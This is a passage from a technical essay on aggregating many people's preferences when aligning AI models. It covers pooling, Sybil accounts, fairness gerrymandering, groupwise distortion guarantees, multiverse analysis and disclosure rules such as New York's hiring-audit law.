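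Linking even two judgements by the same person helps tell the two populations apart. If each person judges the pair twice, 22 per cent of the first population and 28 per cent of the second pick x both times. Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate how much people disagree and correct the training objective to account for it.

They also prove that comparisons alone can support only weighted averages of people's rewards, not max-min or Nash welfare. A developer who wants a lower exponent must therefore set each person's zero point, which affects how badly off that person appears. Whoever sets the zero points gains some of the influence that came from defining the groups.

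### Pooling brings groups back

The standard remedy for noisy estimates is to borrow information from similar people. A simple version mixes a person's own estimate $y_i$ with the average $\bar y_g$ of a reference group:

$$\hat r_i = \lambda\, y_i + (1-\lambda)\, \bar y_g$$

With $\lambda = 1$ each person stands alone, and with $\lambda = 0$ everyone gets the within-group average. A value near one half makes sense if people's true rewards vary about as much as the errors do. Applied to policy X in the four-person example, $\lambda = ½$ gives these results:

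| Reference groups | Estimates for a, b, c, d | X's score at p = 0 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 70, 30, 50, 50 | 47.9 | X |
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 80, 20, 60, 40 | 44.3 | Y |

The final formula counts individuals in both rows, but the choice of reference groups still determines the winner. A developer could describe this choice as a technical detail of the estimation, making it harder to notice than an announced partition.

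Pooling users is tempting because it works. The experiments in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* also compared the resulting policies, using simulated users with sparse feedback and one policy per cluster. With three or five clusters, average reward, Nash welfare and average reward among the worst-off 30 per cent were all higher than with a separate model for each user or one model for everybody. The deployer chooses the number of clusters. Shirali and colleagues likewise consider learning individual rewards impractical at scale, and sort people into "user types" before averaging.

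Pooling doesn't always require dividing people into groups. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models each person's reward as a mixture of features learned from everyone's data. It uses clusters when individuals supply too little data to estimate their own mixtures. No one has to define groups in the mixture approach, but the estimates miss any preference that the shared features can't express.

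Recent tests raise doubts about how much such models learn about individuals. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's fitted reward into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment data from 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared part predicted choices 3 percentage points more accurately than the general reward model they started from. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The personal part did not improve predictions even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, and it made them slightly worse for newcomers with five. The researchers also found no reliable benefit on PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

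The method did recover strong individual preferences when Eldagla and colleagues planted them in the data. They stress that real preferences may be weaker or take a form their model can't capture, so the result doesn't show that people agree. They also corrected a formatting error in the released code of LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The error had made rejected answers recognisable by their brackets and quotation marks, and fixing it cut accuracy from about 98 to 59 per cent.

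If fitted rewards barely differ from person to person, aggregating them with a power mean makes little difference. Everyone appears to want the same thing, and even max-min can't protect a minority whose dissatisfaction doesn't show up in the estimates. Heavy pooling therefore makes a policy look more equal than it is, while noise makes it look less equal.

### Estimating rewards before combining them

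Some methods from 2026 estimate rewards separately from combining them, which at least shows where each choice enters. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for group travel plans. When one AI judge gave each plan one overall score, the order in which the plan discussed the travellers could move the score for the same itinerary from 3.5 to 5.5. The paper's method instead scores the plan separately for each traveller and then takes a weighted average, using weights it calculates before receiving any plan.

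A model trained on this reward scored 7.07 for group utility on a travel benchmark, compared with 6.50 for one trained on the overall score. Its fairness score was 49.82, compared with 46.42. It was the only one of four trained models to beat the untrained model on fairness. These gains come from a weighted sum ($p = 1$ with unequal weights), so they don't show how well a lower exponent would do.

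The designers' rule gives more weight to travellers whose demands are hard to meet. In an illustrative case with three travellers, one with four firm requirements gets 67 per cent of the weight and one with none gets 9 per cent. If the traveller with none invented two, the same formula would raise their weight to 21 per cent. Although nobody has sorted the travellers into groups, they can still increase their influence by how they describe themselves.

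*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses reward models that each represent one simulated person from the 16th, 20th or 21st century. Each model ranks the candidate answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. After being fitted to 20 comparisons per person, the models put 86 to 91 per cent of answer pairs in the same order as the person's true reward. The conditions were favourable because Freedman gave the models the six moral dimensions on which the simulated people differed.

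On most questions, juries from different centuries chose different answers. A mixed jury of 30, with equal numbers from each century, chose one answer about gender equality under plurality voting and another under the Borda count. Even under plurality voting, the mixed jury's most common choice won only 55 per cent of 200 random draws of jurors. Equal numbers per century also give the three groups equal weight, so splitting the 16th century into two cohorts would give its people half the seats instead of a third.

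### One person, one account

Aggregating person by person requires a list of people, but an online platform usually has only a list of accounts. Someone with three accounts counts three times, much as the forty supporters of policy B gained weight when the developer split their group. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, a term that *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) traces to a 2002 paper by Douceur.

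Lower exponents make the attack cheaper. Suppose 100 real people each get 50 from policy X and 40 from Y, and every false account claims a reward of 0.01 from X and 100 from Y:

| Rule | False accounts needed for Y to win |
|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 11 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 3 |
| Max-min | 1 |

If the developer limits rewards to between 10 and 100, the number of accounts needed at $p = 0$ rises to ten, but one account is still enough under max-min.

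A better voting rule can't easily solve this. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) study rules under which nobody gains by casting the same vote again and nobody loses by taking part. Under these rules, adding a copy of a vote can't make the result better or worse for that voter, so if voters are never indifferent between options, the result must stay the same. Such a rule can't distinguish 999 people who agree from one person, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that it can't treat all options neutrally either. Their theorem concerns ranked votes, but max-min over rewards similarly ignores exact copies of a person, and so ignores how many real people hold a view.

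Deleting accounts that look alike doesn't solve the problem either, because they may belong to sincere people who agree, as with voting blocs in Polis. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* points out that very different reports can also come from one source. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), for example, hospitals trained a shared medical model by averaging their updates, and performance collapsed once false participants made up a third of the total. When each false participant added random noise to its updates, those updates resembled one another less than the honest hospitals' updates did, so a filter for duplicates would have flagged the honest hospitals instead.

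The developer therefore has to check identities, and whoever runs the checks decides who is counted. A verified person may still submit opinions that aren't their own. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which 34 per cent of participants on a crowdsourcing platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. The AI-generated answers were more alike than human ones, so a thousand verified people could submit far fewer than a thousand independent views.

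### Gerrymandering with similarity

Research on fairness in prediction also offers an alternative to groups. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires a system to treat similar people similarly. In the version for scores, two people's scores must not differ by more than the people themselves do, on some agreed measure. Dwork and colleagues hoped to prevent the manipulation that group measures allow, but Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that individual fairness permits manipulation too.

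In one proof, the manipulator keeps the measure of distance and "folds" the scores. For example, a system might rate job applicants fairly, with most members of one group scoring between 50 and 70. The manipulator leaves scores below 50 unchanged, reverses the order between 50 and 70 by replacing each score $x$ with $100 - x$, and subtracts 40 from every score above 70. An applicant with 68 drops to 32, below one who had 52 and now has 48. An applicant with 90 drops to 50 and would still pass a threshold of 50, which the other two now miss. No two scores have moved further apart, so the new system still counts as individually fair.

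The other proof relies on the designer's choice of features and distance. If the features identify everyone uniquely, as fingerprints do, the designer can set the distance between any two people to 1. When scores run from 0 to 1, two people's scores can never differ by more than that distance, so every possible scoring system passes. If the designer instead records no differences between people, the system must give everyone the same score.

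Neither proof shows that a power mean over people is open to gerrymandering. The formula doesn't use similarity between people, and Räz doesn't discuss combining rewards. Once each person's reward is settled, the invariance theorem still holds. The result is a warning about the earlier stages, where developers do use similarity, for example to choose the reference groups for pooling. A developer may pool b with a if they compare people by age, or with d if they compare them by region. In the example with $\lambda = ½$, that choice is enough to change the winner, though this follows from the arithmetic of pooling and not from Räz's theorems.

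### Claims that belong to groups

Some objections to person-by-person aggregation would remain even if every reward were exact and every account genuine. One is that some claims seem to belong to a group rather than to its individual members. For example, speakers of a small language have an interest in its survival that none of them can secure alone. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, recognises rights that peoples hold collectively. On this view, a developer who considers only individuals leaves out the claims of groups.

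The usual reply is that members' rewards can reflect these claims. A speaker who cares about the language will get a low reward from a policy that neglects it. But the rewards can miss this if developers only ask speakers to compare single answers. In one conversation, a bilingual speaker may well prefer a fluent answer in the majority language to a clumsy one in their own. Thousands of such choices would favour dropping the small language, although hardly any of its speakers want that. Asking them to compare whole policies would reveal this.

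The reply also leaves small communities with little weight. Suppose a million people get 50 from the current policy, and dropping a language would reduce the reward of its 2,000 speakers to 5. At $p = 0$, a gain of a quarter of a point for everyone else would outweigh this loss. Defenders of group claims will say that the extinction of a language is worse than this calculation implies. An individualist can answer that 2,000 people shouldn't count for more than 2,000, and that anyone who wants stronger protection for the badly off should lower the exponent. With exact rewards, max-min would keep the language.

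Treaty rights are harder to express as rewards. If a people has the right to decide how others use its sacred stories, a developer who overrides its decision wrongs that people even if most members wouldn't have minded. Adding up the members' rewards measures how much they would lose, but the right concerns who decides. It works better as a limit on which policies are eligible, applied before the developer compares any scores. Someone still has to establish who belongs to the people and who speaks for it, but a treaty normally leaves that to the people's own institutions rather than the developer.

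## Guarantees for many overlapping groups at once

Whoever draws a partition can hide a badly served minority inside a group that does well on average. Another defence against this replaces the partition with a long list of groups that may overlap, and requires a good result for every group. The list could cover a 60-year-old Black woman as a woman, as a Black person, as someone over 50, and under each combination of these. A developer would then have to leave several groups off the list to hide how the policy treats her.

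### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, developed this idea for rules that accept or reject people. In their example, race and sex each split the population in half, independently of each other, and the rule accepts only Black men and white women:

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
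| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A rule can reject every Black woman and every white man while an auditor who compares only men with women, or Black people with white people, finds no difference. New York's hiring audits would catch this case because they also report combinations of sex and race, but they would miss the same pattern in sex and age.

Demanding equality for every possible group doesn't work. Any rule that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong, and a critic can always define that set afterwards. Kearns and colleagues therefore allow only groups that a simple formula can pick out from chosen protected attributes. Examples are "women over 50", or everyone for whom a weighted sum of attributes passes a threshold. They measure a rule's unfairness to a group as

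$$\text{group's share of the population} \times |\text{group's acceptance rate} - \text{overall rate}|$$

For Black women in the example, this is ¼ × ½ = 0.125. Multiplying by the group's share stops tiny groups with unreliable rates from dominating, but it also weakens the protection for small groups. If a rule accepts about half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1 per cent of them, its unfairness to that group is only about 0.005, which a developer with a tolerance of 0.01 could ignore.

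### The Learner and the Auditor

To train a rule that is fair to every group in the collection, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms, the Learner and the Auditor. In each round, the Auditor looks for the group that the Learner's rules so far treat most unfairly. If the unfairness exceeds the tolerance, the Auditor adds a penalty for that group. The Learner then looks for the rule with the lowest total of prediction errors and accumulated penalties. The final system picks at random among the rules from all the rounds. One version of this game provably gets close to the most accurate fair system in a reasonable number of steps, if both algorithms can solve their search problems.

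The researchers tested a simpler version on data about 1,994 US communities, using it to predict which had high rates of violent crime. The Auditor could define groups by weighted sums of 18 attributes, mostly about race. Always predicting low crime would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. The most accurate system was wrong about 12 per cent of the time, with an unfairness of 0.025 in the worst group the Auditor found. Unfairness here concerned low-crime communities that the system wrongly flagged, and 0.025 could mean a ten-point gap for a group whose low-crime communities make up a quarter of the data. Removing all the unfairness the Auditor could find raised the error to about 21 per cent. Kearns and colleagues trained and tested on the same data, so these figures show that the game can work but not how well it would do on new cases.

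### Why the Auditor's search is hard

Eighteen yes-or-no attributes define about 387 million groups if a definition can require, exclude or ignore each one. The main obstacle is finding the worst-treated group among so many. Collecting enough data is less of a problem, because the sample needed to estimate rates for all the groups grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. The task is to find a rule from a given class that predicts some labels a little better than guessing, if one exists, without assuming that any rule in the class predicts them well. In an audit, the labels are the system's own decisions. Suppose a lender approves half of all applicants but only 30 per cent of a group that makes up a fifth of them. Guessing "rejected" for this group and "approved" for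 everyone else is right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. So a mistreated group gives a rule that beats guessing. Conversely, if a rule beats guessing, the system must treat the people the rule picks out, or the rest, differently from average.

Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always solve this problem, even for simple classes of groups. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) proves that the search stays hard even when the attributes are independent and normally distributed, and each group consists of everyone on one side of a plane through the centre, which is exactly half the population. If learning with errors, a problem widely used in cryptography, is as hard as experts believe, then with many attributes no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding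 a group with even a small fraction of the worst group's unfairness.

In their construction, a secret vector defines the mistreated half of the population. In principle, somebody who knows the vector could build a system that disadvantages that half, and an outside auditor could not find the group. These are worst-case results, and neither paper reports a real system like this. Kearns and colleagues found unfair groups with ordinary linear regression, but an auditor whose search finds nothing can't be sure that no unfair group exists. With a short list of named groups, the auditor can check each one.

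### Distortion

Equality between groups is also a doubtful goal for training. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, warn that as the number of groups grows, a developer may only be able to achieve equality by making trivial predictions or by deliberately making worse predictions for some groups. They instead propose that a single predictor should do nearly as well for every group as the best predictor for that group within some benchmark class.

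Applying this standard to preference training requires a measure of how much reward people miss out on. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt one from voting theory:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{highest average reward achievable}}{\text{average reward achieved}}$$

A distortion of 1 is ideal, and 1.25 means people get 80 per cent of what they could have had. An alignment method's distortion is the worst value over all possible populations.

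Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and multiply the difference in rewards by a number $\beta$ in the Bradley–Terry formula, so people's choices follow their rewards more reliably when $\beta$ is higher. Their proof uses populations like one with $\beta = 4$ in which answer A is worth 1 to 17 per cent of people and 0 to the other 83 per cent. Every other answer is worth 0 to the minority and 0.1 to the majority. When A is compared with another answer, the minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks the other answer only 60 per cent of the time, so A wins half its comparisons, as does every other answer. No method can distinguish A from the other answers using these choices, even though A's average reward is 0.17 and theirs is 0.083.

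The lowest distortion that any method can guarantee under these conditions is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

This bound is 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 2.07 for $\beta = 4$ and 5.0 for $\beta = 10$. It rises because people who always pick the answer they prefer reveal nothing about how much they prefer it. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this bound when there are enough comparisons. It looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats in pairwise comparisons. A lottery here is a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers, and "Nash" refers to Nash equilibrium, not Nash welfare. RLHF can do much worse, since its distortion may grow exponentially in $\beta$ when the trained model has to stay close to the starting model.

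NLHF's guarantee covers the average over the whole population, so it doesn't rule out a very bad result for a particular group.

### A guarantee for each group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list. Its method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), starts from $K$ groups that someone has specified in advance. The groups may overlap but must together include everyone. The method requires each user's group memberships, both in training and afterwards, because it can give different users different lotteries.

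If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could run NLHF separately in each one. When groups overlap, a user can belong to several but can get only one lottery. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group would avoid this conflict, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most of them with little data.

GLHF keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries of the groups they belong to. The user then compares two answers, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the winner in the lotteries of all their groups. Groups whose lotteries would have beaten the mixture gain weight. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds.

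The benchmark for each group is the best lottery the developer could have given all its members. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most the bound above, and a group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite answer that the policy is allowed to give every time. This guarantee is stronger than that of max-min training, which can leave a group that isn't the worst off far from its own best result.

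With $T$ users in total, of whom a share $p_k$ belong to group $k$, the error in that group's guarantee shrinks roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{T\,p_k}}$$

Only members of a group provide evidence about it, and $T p_k$ is the expected number of members in the sample. A group with 1 per cent of the users therefore needs a total sample ten times as large as a group with 10 per cent does. The number of groups matters much less. Each additional group adds another chance that some estimate will be badly wrong, but the probability of a large error falls exponentially as the amount of data grows, so a modest increase in data makes up for many more groups.

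Suppose there are four answers and six groups, and the developer wants 95 per cent confidence that no other lottery beats the policy by more than ten percentage points in any group. With the settings that Brodkey and colleagues use in their experiments, the full formula requires about 194,000 comparisons from the smallest group. With 600 groups, that number rises to about 376,000. Proofs of this kind usually require far more data than a method needs in practice.

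### Coffee ratings and simulated readers

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings from a public coffee tasting. They set some people aside to help choose the groups, which left 3,369 respondents who had each rated the same four coffees. They generated one comparison per person from these ratings for training. They measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of training. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with less coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

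In the second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The researchers combined its ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. The average distortion in the worst group was:

| Method | Coffee | Simulated readers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
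| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally likely, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, training a single lottery for everyone left the worst-off group further from its best result than picking coffees at random did. The trained lotteries moved towards the coffees that most people liked, which older people, women and less expert drinkers tended to like less. GLHF avoided this, and its distortion was lower than NLHF's in all six groups. Random choice did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

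The comparison favours GLHF, because only GLHF was given the groups. The experiments therefore show that this information helps, but not that GLHF uses it better than other methods would. The main results also assume that people always choose the option they rated higher, in which case the theoretical bound is infinite. With noisier choices ($\beta = 4$), the results were similar, at 1.09 against 1.27 for coffee.

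Brodkey and colleagues disclose that they chose the groups by judgement after exploring the coffee data, partly because some groups' tastes differed from the majority's. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but a developer who did this would be choosing groups after seeing the rewards. In the second study they followed a fixed rule. They started with eight candidates and took the four groups whose ratings agreed least with the overall ratings, plus one more typical group. A developer could announce such a rule in advance, although somebody would still have to supply the candidates.

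### What the author of the list can still do

Whoever defines the groups has less influence with a list than with a partition. When the developer split the forty supporters of policy B into two groups of twenty, their weight doubled. GLHF's guarantee has no weights, so each group of twenty would get the same guarantee as the forty did, and the sixty would keep theirs. Adding a group only adds a requirement and somewhat increases the data needed.

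Whoever writes the list of groups can still leave some out. Suppose Black men and white women get a reward of 1 from answer A and 0 from B, while Black women and white men get the reverse. If the list contains only men, women, Black people, white people and everyone, the best fixed lottery gives each of these groups an average of ½. Giving everyone answer A also does this, so all five groups have a distortion of 1 even though half the population gets a reward of 0. Adding the four combinations of race and sex to the list would rule this out.

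A group can also be left out indirectly. Rothblum and Yona point out that someone who wants to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group, or choose a benchmark class that contains only bad options for it. GLHF's benchmark has a similar weakness because it includes only lotteries within a set distance of the starting model. At the distance used in the experiments, training can raise the frequency of a group's favourite answer from 1 per cent to at most 22 per cent. A group that values only that answer would then get a reward of 0.22, yet its distortion would be 1, the best possible value.

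Overlap can also make a policy look better across groups than it is for the population. Suppose three users all want answer A, and one group contains users 1 and 2 while another contains users 2 and 3. A policy that gives A only to user 2 achieves half of the best possible average in each group, but only a third in the population, because user 2 is counted in both groups. Adding the whole population as a group reveals this shortfall.

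Outsiders can sometimes extend the list of groups. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) lets them submit a group that a trained model serves badly, together with a better model for that group. An algorithm then builds the improvement into the main model without making it less accurate for other groups. However, *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) notes that this method cannot correct for unrepresentative data or missing features, so it cannot help a group that the developer never recorded.

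### One policy for everyone

GLHF can satisfy groups that disagree because it gives them different answers. If two groups want opposite answers and everyone must get the same lottery, one group gets its preferred answer at most half the time, so its distortion is at least 2. With ten groups that each want a different answer, some group's distortion is at least 10. No algorithm that gives everyone the same lottery can avoid this, however much data it has.

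The guarantee is therefore least useful in the cases that most need aggregation, such as when a government wants one system for all its citizens or a rule about refusals affects bystanders. Even where a model could vary its answers by group, a developer may not want it to tell each political group what that group likes to hear. Some users will also prefer not to reveal which groups they belong to, and GLHF can then account only for the memberships it has data on.

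If a single policy has to serve everyone, the developer is back to weighing groups against each other, and the list affects the result again. In the four-person example, X gives rewards of 90, 10, 50 and 50 and Y gives everyone 47. Under max-min over a list of groups, the winner depends on which groups are on it:

| Groups on the list | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 | 47 | X |
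| Everyone, {a, b}, {c, d} | 50 | 47 | X |
| Everyone, {a, b}, {c, d}, {b, d} | 30 | 47 | Y |
| Every possible group | 10 | 47 | Y |

Each added group lowers a policy's score or leaves it the same. The last row includes groups of one person. Since no group's average can be below the reward of its worst-off member, protecting every group in that row means maximising the reward of the worst-off individual. Nobody can then manipulate the result by leaving a group out, but errors in individual estimates have their greatest effect.

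### Protecting every group above a minimum size

A compromise is to protect every group that contains at least a share $\alpha$ of the people, without naming the groups. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, developed a training method of this kind for prediction. For rewards, the worst group of that size is the worst-off $\alpha$ of the population, and the score is that group's average reward. With $\alpha = ½$, X scores 30, the average of 10 and 50, and Y wins. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is the ordinary average and X wins. In a large population with rewards in the same proportions, X wins only if $\alpha$ is above about 93 per cent.

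This replaces the list with a single number, which is much easier to debate in public. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) suggests a way to avoid choosing that number too. The developer instead sets a minimum acceptable result and reports the smallest $\alpha$ for which every group of that size meets it.

But ranking people by reward again requires reliable estimates for individuals. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* also allows a coarser version, which averages the results of people with the same features and then looks for the worst-off share. As with pooling, somebody has to choose the features. If they choose age and region, a badly served language minority spread evenly across both would lower every average slightly and never show up as a group.

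## Publishing the groups so that others can contest them

Each of these defences still requires somebody to choose the categories on a list, the features for pooling or the minimum size of a protected group. The developer can also publish those choices, with enough data for outsiders to challenge them.

### What a disclosure should contain

Suppose a developer groups 600 users by age into three bands of 200 and combines the bands at $p = 0$ with size weights. Policy Y gives everyone 48. Policy X gives the bands averages of 60, 50 and 40, so it scores 49.3 and wins. If the developer publishes only the names of the groups, outsiders learn that it sorted people by age, which sounds harmless. Adding the sizes, weights and averages lets them check the arithmetic, but X still looks fine. The problem only appears once someone divides the bands by region. With 100 people in each cell, all getting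 the same reward, X gives:

| Age | North | South | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 to 59 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 60 and over | 20 | 60 | 40 |

Older northerners get 20 from X, less than half of what they would get from Y. The results by age band don't show this because older southerners do well from X.

Outsiders could have spotted the problem from a measure of the spread within each group. The most useful one here is the geometric mean of the members' rewards, because the developer combines the groups at $p = 0$. The geometric means of the three bands are 56.6, 49.0 and 34.6, and they combine to 45.8, which is X's score when each person is a separate group. X's ordinary average is 50. Every partition gives X a score between these two numbers, and Y's 48 lies between them, so outsiders can tell that some other grouping would reverse the result. They need the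 table of cells to find out which one. The average of a merged group is the weighted average of its cells, so anyone with this table can score all 203 ways of merging the six cells into groups.

A full disclosure would therefore contain:

- the definition of each group, including its cut-points and the rule for people who fit several groups or none
- each group's size and weight, along with the exponent and the zero point of the reward scale
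- the average reward and the spread within each group, for every policy the developer considered
- the groupings that the developer rejected, with its reasons
- the policy that each rejected grouping would have selected

The last item is the most informative and takes the most computation to produce. For exact results, the developer would have to train a new model for every alternative grouping. It could instead keep a shortlist of trained models and rescore them under each grouping, which takes only arithmetic but misses any policy not on the shortlist. Some projects can publish data on this scale, as Anthropic did when it released the votes and code from its Collective Constitutional AI trial.

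### Multiverse analysis

A developer who chooses which alternatives to report can leave out the awkward ones. Multiverse analysis makes this harder. Psychologists introduced it in 2016 in response to doubts about whether published findings were reliable. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each decision in a study, repeats the analysis for every combination of options, and reports all the results.

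Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied this method to models that predict which Americans have public health insurance. Their data came from a census survey and covered people under 65 with incomes below $30,000. Nine design decisions, such as the type of model and whether to sort ages into bins, produced 61,440 models. The researchers then evaluated each model in 28 ways by varying three further decisions:

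- whether to compare White people with everyone else, or to compare every racial group separately
- whether to leave out of the test any racial groups that the training data had left out
- whether to test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or US citizens

They scored fairness by the larger of two gaps between groups, one in how often a model recognises people who have coverage and the other in how often it wrongly predicts coverage for people who don't. A score of 0 means no gap and 1 means the largest possible gap. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the lowest and highest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 when the researchers compared every group on the full data, but 0 under another evaluation.

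These figures overstate the effect of the choice of groups alone. For most models, only two of the 28 evaluations include everyone, and the rest also change who is included. Some of the variation is probably noise, since the smallest racial group made up about 0.01 per cent of the data and a rate for a handful of people can easily be 0 or 1. But the direction of the effect is clear, because comparing White people with everyone else merges eight categories into one, and merging can never widen the largest gap. Simson and colleagues found that this grouping could consistently mask unequal treatment of minorities.

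A multiverse for stakeholder groups would vary only the partition. For the 600 users, a short version could look like this:

| Grouping | X's score | Y's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 50.0 | 48 | X |
| North and South | 49.9 | 48 | X |
| Under 60, and 60 or over | 49.5 | 48 | X |
| Three age bands | 49.3 | 48 | X |
| Age and region combined | 45.8 | 48 | Y |

X wins four times out of five, but this count means little, because the developer could add ten more ways to cut the age bands and X might win under all of them. The individual results are more informative, especially if outsiders can add their own groupings. Large multiverses take a lot of computation. In the insurance case, a random 1 per cent of the combinations was enough to identify the decisions that mattered most. But a sample that small could easily miss the one grouping that changes the winner, so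 it is better for finding influential decisions than for showing that no grouping changes the winner.

Simson and colleagues warn against using a multiverse analysis to search for the evaluation with the best score. A developer who ran one before settling its groups could use the results to rig them. It should therefore commit to one partition first and publish the analysis afterwards.

### When a complaint is justified

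A reversal in such a table doesn't prove that the developer wronged anybody, since there may be good reasons for preferring the age bands. Research on electoral districts offers a stricter test. *Locally Fair Partitioning* (Agarwal, Ko and colleagues, 2021) calls voters unhappy if the other party has the majority in their district. A deviating group is a possible district, in one piece and of roughly the right size, where unhappy voters of one party would form the majority. These voters have a justified complaint, because they could have won a differently drawn district. The paper calls a map locally fair if it has no deviating group.

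Suppose ten voters live along a road: three red, then four blue, then three red. If the map cuts the road in the middle, red wins both districts by three to two. A district running from the third voter to the seventh would contain four blue voters, all of them unhappy, so it is a deviating group. Now suppose the blue voters are spread out so that no five consecutive voters include more than two of them. Red still wins both districts, but blue has no justified complaint, because no district could have a blue majority.

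The test checks one district at a time. Drawing the blue district in the middle of the road would leave two voters at one end and three at the other, too few at either end for a district of five. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that for some arrangements of voters, every map has a deviating group. A complaint can therefore be justified even when every possible map would draw one.

*All Politics is Local* (Ko, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) extends the test to real maps. It proves that checking a map for deviating groups is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. But once someone has proposed a particular district, checking the complaint only requires counting votes. This favours a complaints system, where many outsiders can search for deviating groups and the decision-maker only has to check what they find.

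For each of seven states, the researchers generated 1,000 maps without using any voting data. They then tested every district in those maps as a possible deviating group, using votes from the 2016 presidential election. Any deviating group found this way is real, but the search can miss some. The table gives the share of maps in which they found none, first when unhappy voters of one party had to make up more than half of the proposed district and then when they had to exceed 55 per cent:

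| State | More than 50% | More than 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 100% | 100% |
| Wisconsin | 76.9% | 94.0% |
| Maryland | 26.7% | 31.5% |
| Pennsylvania | 12.0% | 95.2% |
| North Carolina | 4.9% | 63.9% |
| Texas | 2.8% | 26.0% |
| Michigan | 0.3% | 35.2% |

In Massachusetts, one party won every district on every map, yet the search found no justified complaint, as in the example of the scattered blue voters on the road. Of the official maps in the other six states, only Wisconsin's passed. Locally fair maps were about as compact as the others and had similar seat shares, with slightly fewer competitive districts. Pennsylvania's results show that whoever sets the threshold can make complaints succeed against nearly every map or almost none.

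For stakeholder groups, an equivalent complaint could have four conditions:

1. The complainants form a group that recorded attributes can define, above a published minimum size.
2. They get a lower average reward from the chosen policy than from another policy the developer could have chosen.
3. The other policy would have won if they had been a separate group and nothing else had changed.
4. The result holds in data that the complainants didn't use to find it.

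Older northerners meet the first three. If the developer separates them from the oldest band, X's score falls from 49.3 to 47.0, below Y's 48. Southerners under 30 also do worse under X, with 40 instead of 48, but separating them lowers X's score only to 48.4, so X still wins. They lose because other people's interests outweigh theirs, and the grouping doesn't change the result.

The third condition needs a rule for weights. If every group had equal weight, the forty supporters of policy B in the earlier example could split themselves alphabetically and win a complaint only because the split gave them more weight. To prevent this, the complainants and the rest of their old group should share that group's weight in proportion to their numbers. The fourth condition protects the developer from critics who test 20 attributes and report the one that shows a difference by chance.

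### Local Law 144 as a test of disclosure

New York's hiring law relies heavily on publication, since employers must post their audits and tell job seekers when they use an automated tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examines how well this worked in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. After some follow-up, the researchers confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

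The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have sent their notices by email or posted their audits where the students didn't find them. The largest uncertainty is whether the law applied to them, because employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to count. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Two companies can use the same software and reach different conclusions, and outsiders can't check either one. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the absence of an audit doesn't show whether an employer has complied.

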